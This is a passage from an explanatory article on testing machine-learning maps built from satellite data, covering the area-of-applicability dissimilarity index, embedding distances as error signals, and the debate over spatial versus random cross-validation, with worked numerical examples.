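Satellite data can contain a signal that survives stricter testing. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) mapped old-growth forest, which has grown for centuries with little human disturbance, in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. Four earlier maps of old-growth or similar forest there gave areas from 20,865 to 64,146 hectares. For training and testing, the researchers had 1,016 expert-confirmed parcels of old-growth forest and 3,837 parcels of younger forest.

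The inputs were terrain and distance to roads, plus one of three sets of satellite features. One set was conventional measurements from the Sentinel satellites, such as colour and seasonal greenness. The other two were embeddings from the networks AlphaEarth and TESSERA, which summarise a year of satellite data for each 10-metre pixel as 64 and 128 numbers respectively. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.21 for random guessing.

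With blocks of territory held out but no buffer around them, TESSERA scored 0.84, which was 0.08 above both the Sentinel features and AlphaEarth. Deleting the training data within 10 kilometres of each test block reduced TESSERA's lead to 0.04 over Sentinel (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.11) and 0.03 over AlphaEarth (−0.04 to 0.10). These intervals are wide enough to allow either no advantage or one as large as before.

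With the buffer, each set of satellite features added between 0.21 and 0.25 to the score from terrain and roads alone. Unlike in the biomass model, the images still improved predictions 10 kilometres from the training data. But all the parcels lie in one mountain range, so the test can't show how well the model would work in the Alps.

### Marking where a map applies

A mapmaker can also check whether the predictors at a new place resemble those at the training sites, which requires no measurements from the new place. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) turned this idea into a five-step procedure.

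1. Rescale every predictor by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the model. For a random forest, this is the increase in error when one shuffles that predictor's values.
3. For each place on the map, find the distance to the nearest training site in this weighted feature space.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training sites. The result is the dissimilarity index.
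5. Compute the same index for every training site, using the nearest site in a different cross-validation fold. Discard outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.

Places with an index at or below the threshold make up the area of applicability, where Meyer and Pebesma expect the model's average error to match its cross-validation error.

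For example, suppose a soil model uses rainfall, with a training standard deviation of 200 millimetres and an importance of 3, and elevation, with a standard deviation of 100 metres and an importance of 1. A new place has 1,000 millimetres of rain and an elevation of 600 metres, and its nearest training site has 900 millimetres and 300 metres. Rainfall differs by 0.5 standard deviations, or 1.5 after weighting, and elevation differs by 3 standard deviations, or 3 after weighting. The distance is √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.35. If training sites are 3.8 apart on average, the index is 3.35 / 3.8 = 0.88.

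If the quartiles of the cross-validated index are 0.15 and 0.30, values above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.525 count as outliers. If the largest value below that is 0.51, the threshold is 0.51, and the new place is outside the area of applicability because its index is higher.

The index also gives the right result for the circle of training points from the first section. The centre is at distance 3 from every training point, and the training points are 3.82 apart on average, so the centre's index is 3/3.82 = 0.79. With many points on the circle and random folds, the threshold is close to zero, so the centre falls outside the area of applicability even though it lies inside the convex hull.

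Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where the true value was a known function of climate. The error inside the area of applicability agreed on average with the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was much larger. In one map made from 50 sites, the cross-validation error was 0.08, the true error inside the area was 0.07, and the true error outside it was 0.44. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error across that map. The spread among the forest's trees, which many mapmakers publish as uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors.

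The choice of folds changes the size of the area of applicability. In another simulation, 500 sites lay in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.019 and a small area, because nearly every held-out site had a close neighbour. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so both estimates were somewhat optimistic but roughly right. The error from random folds does not hold for the parts of the map outside its small area.

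These simulations favour the method because the predictors fully determined the true values, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the link between index and error will be weaker when the predictors are poor, as they were for biomass in central Africa. They also describe the area of applicability as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, since the index does not account for anything missing from the model.

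I think the importance weights are another weakness, because they come from the training data. If all the training sites are in lowlands, elevation may hardly affect the predictions there and so get a low importance, even though it matters a great deal in mountains. If elevation had an importance of 0.2 instead of 1, the index in the example would fall to about 0.48. A place 300 metres higher than its nearest training site would then be inside the area if the threshold stayed at 0.51.

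### The index as a Gaussian process variance

In the conference abstract *Gaussian Processes for vegetation traits global mapping*, Martínez-Ferrer, Moreno-Martínez and colleagues (2023) propose using a Gaussian process's predictive variance to detect extrapolation. They report that this variance is related to a version of the dissimilarity index.

We can see the connection in the one-point example. Multiplying a predictor by its importance before measuring distance has the same effect as giving it a shorter length-scale in a squared-exponential kernel. If we also choose the overall scale so that a distance of 1 equals the average distance between training sites, and take only the nearest site into account, the variance at a new place is

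v = 1 − exp(−DI²),

where DI is the dissimilarity index and the prior variance is 1. An index of 0.51 gives a variance of 0.23, and an index of 0.88 gives 0.54. Setting a threshold on the index is then the same as setting one on the variance.

The two measures differ when all the training data are used. A Gaussian process uses every training site, and additional sites can only lower its variance, so this formula gives an upper limit on the variance. The index is the same whether a place has one training site at a given distance or fifty. Meyer and Pebesma list this as an open problem, and *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, adds a count of the training points within the threshold.

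The index's main advantage over a Gaussian process's variance is that its threshold comes from the distances at which the model has been tested. The variance isn't tied to measured errors in this way, and it can be far too small if the kernel is wrong.

### Distance between embeddings

Many mapmakers now use embeddings as predictors, so they need to know whether distance between embeddings indicates error. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with canopy height taken from an existing global map. They fitted a linear model to predict height from AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, then measured each new pixel's average distance to its five nearest training pixels, giving more weight to the numbers that mattered more in the model. They then computed the rank correlation between this distance and the prediction error.

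| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Rank correlation of distance with error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | The other continents | 0.34 | +0.44 |
| The other continents | Europe | 0.68 | −0.04 |

Distance helped predict error for the model trained on Europe alone, but not for predictions in Europe. In the second test, 92.5 per cent of Europe fell inside the area of applicability, so there were few unfamiliar pixels to detect. The remaining errors presumably had other causes, such as a different relationship between canopy height and the satellite signal.

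Benson and colleagues suspected that each of the 64 numbers mixes unrelated things, which could make forest and cropland look alike. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 64 numbers as 1,024, of which only about 16 are non-zero for any pixel. On 88 held-out areas at increasing distance from the training data, distances in this code ranked the errors in canopy height better in 77 cases, with a median gain of 0.17 in the correlation. For elevation, the code did better in only 41 cases and the median gain was zero. An untrained random code of the same size did as well as the trained one for canopy height, so the gain did not come from learning more meaningful features. Benson and colleagues conclude that maps of the area of applicability can show which places deserve a closer look, but not where a model stops being valid.

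### The dispute over how to test a map

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that mapmakers need not always hold out whole regions, despite what the biomass study might suggest. They treat a map's accuracy as its average error over a defined area, and say the right way to estimate it is to visit places picked at random from that area. If surveyors measure biomass at 100 such places and find an average absolute error of 30 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the average is 25/√100, or 2.5 tonnes per hectare. This calculation needs no assumption about spatial autocorrelation, because the random choice of places makes the measurements independent.

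They also object that holding out whole areas can make the test harder than the mapping task. If every place on a map lies within 5 kilometres of a measurement, holding out blocks 100 kilometres wide tests predictions at distances that never occur in making the map. In their simulation, which used biomass in the Amazon basin, spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the error when the samples were spread at random or nearly so. Random folds greatly underestimated it when the samples were clustered, which agrees with Ploton and colleagues. Both sides therefore accept that random folds give misleading results for clustered data, but they disagree about what to do when a random sample is too expensive.

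ISRIC (2021), the soil-information institute where Heuvelink is a senior researcher, acknowledges that random sampling is not always feasible, partly because of its cost. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, point out that none of the prominent global maps they discuss is based on a random sample. The mapmakers merged whatever data existed, most of it from Europe and North America and much of it from a few heavily studied sites. Meyer and Pebesma argue that a map should be tested on predictions similar to those it has to make, and that mapmakers should grey out areas whose predictors are too unlike the training data. Errors also spread from one map to the next, because many global maps use the same modelled soil map as an input, and that soil map itself uses modelled climate maps.

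### Matching the test to the map

Two proposals from 2026 try to build a test that is as hard as the map's own task. In one, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) measure how far each place on the map is from its nearest sample, then choose folds so that held-out samples are about as far from their training data. The folds are almost random if the samples cover the map evenly, and compact blocks if the samples are clustered.

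The researchers reran the Amazon simulation 100 times with four arrangements of samples: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a separate region. The matched folds gave reliable error estimates for the first three. When the whole map lay outside the sampled region, even the matched folds and the spatial blocks underestimated the error, because predictor values in the new region differed from any in the tests. The estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. Meyer helped to develop both methods, so tests by other groups would be useful.

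Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, keep the held-out errors but weight them. The estimated error is

Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the error on held-out sample i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and make the tests match the map in distance to the nearest sample and in environmental conditions. Suppose that 80 per cent of the tests are within 10 kilometres of a training site, with an average error of 10, and the rest are farther away, with an average error of 25. The plain average is 13. If 70 per cent of the map is more than 10 kilometres from a sample, the weighted error is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25 = 20.5.

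The correction can also lower the estimated error. For a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany, Brenning and Suesse found that standard cross-validation overestimated the error because the monitoring stations did not represent the country as a whole. A regional holdout is therefore not always the safer choice, and a bad score on one does not prove that a map is inaccurate.

Weighting works only if the tests include cases like those on the map. If no held-out sample lies more than 200 kilometres from its training data, weighting cannot estimate the error at 1,000 kilometres. Estimating the error in an unsampled country requires measurements there, though the number of sites can be modest. With the same spread of errors as in the biomass example, 30 randomly chosen sites would give the average error with a standard error of about 4.6 tonnes per hectare.
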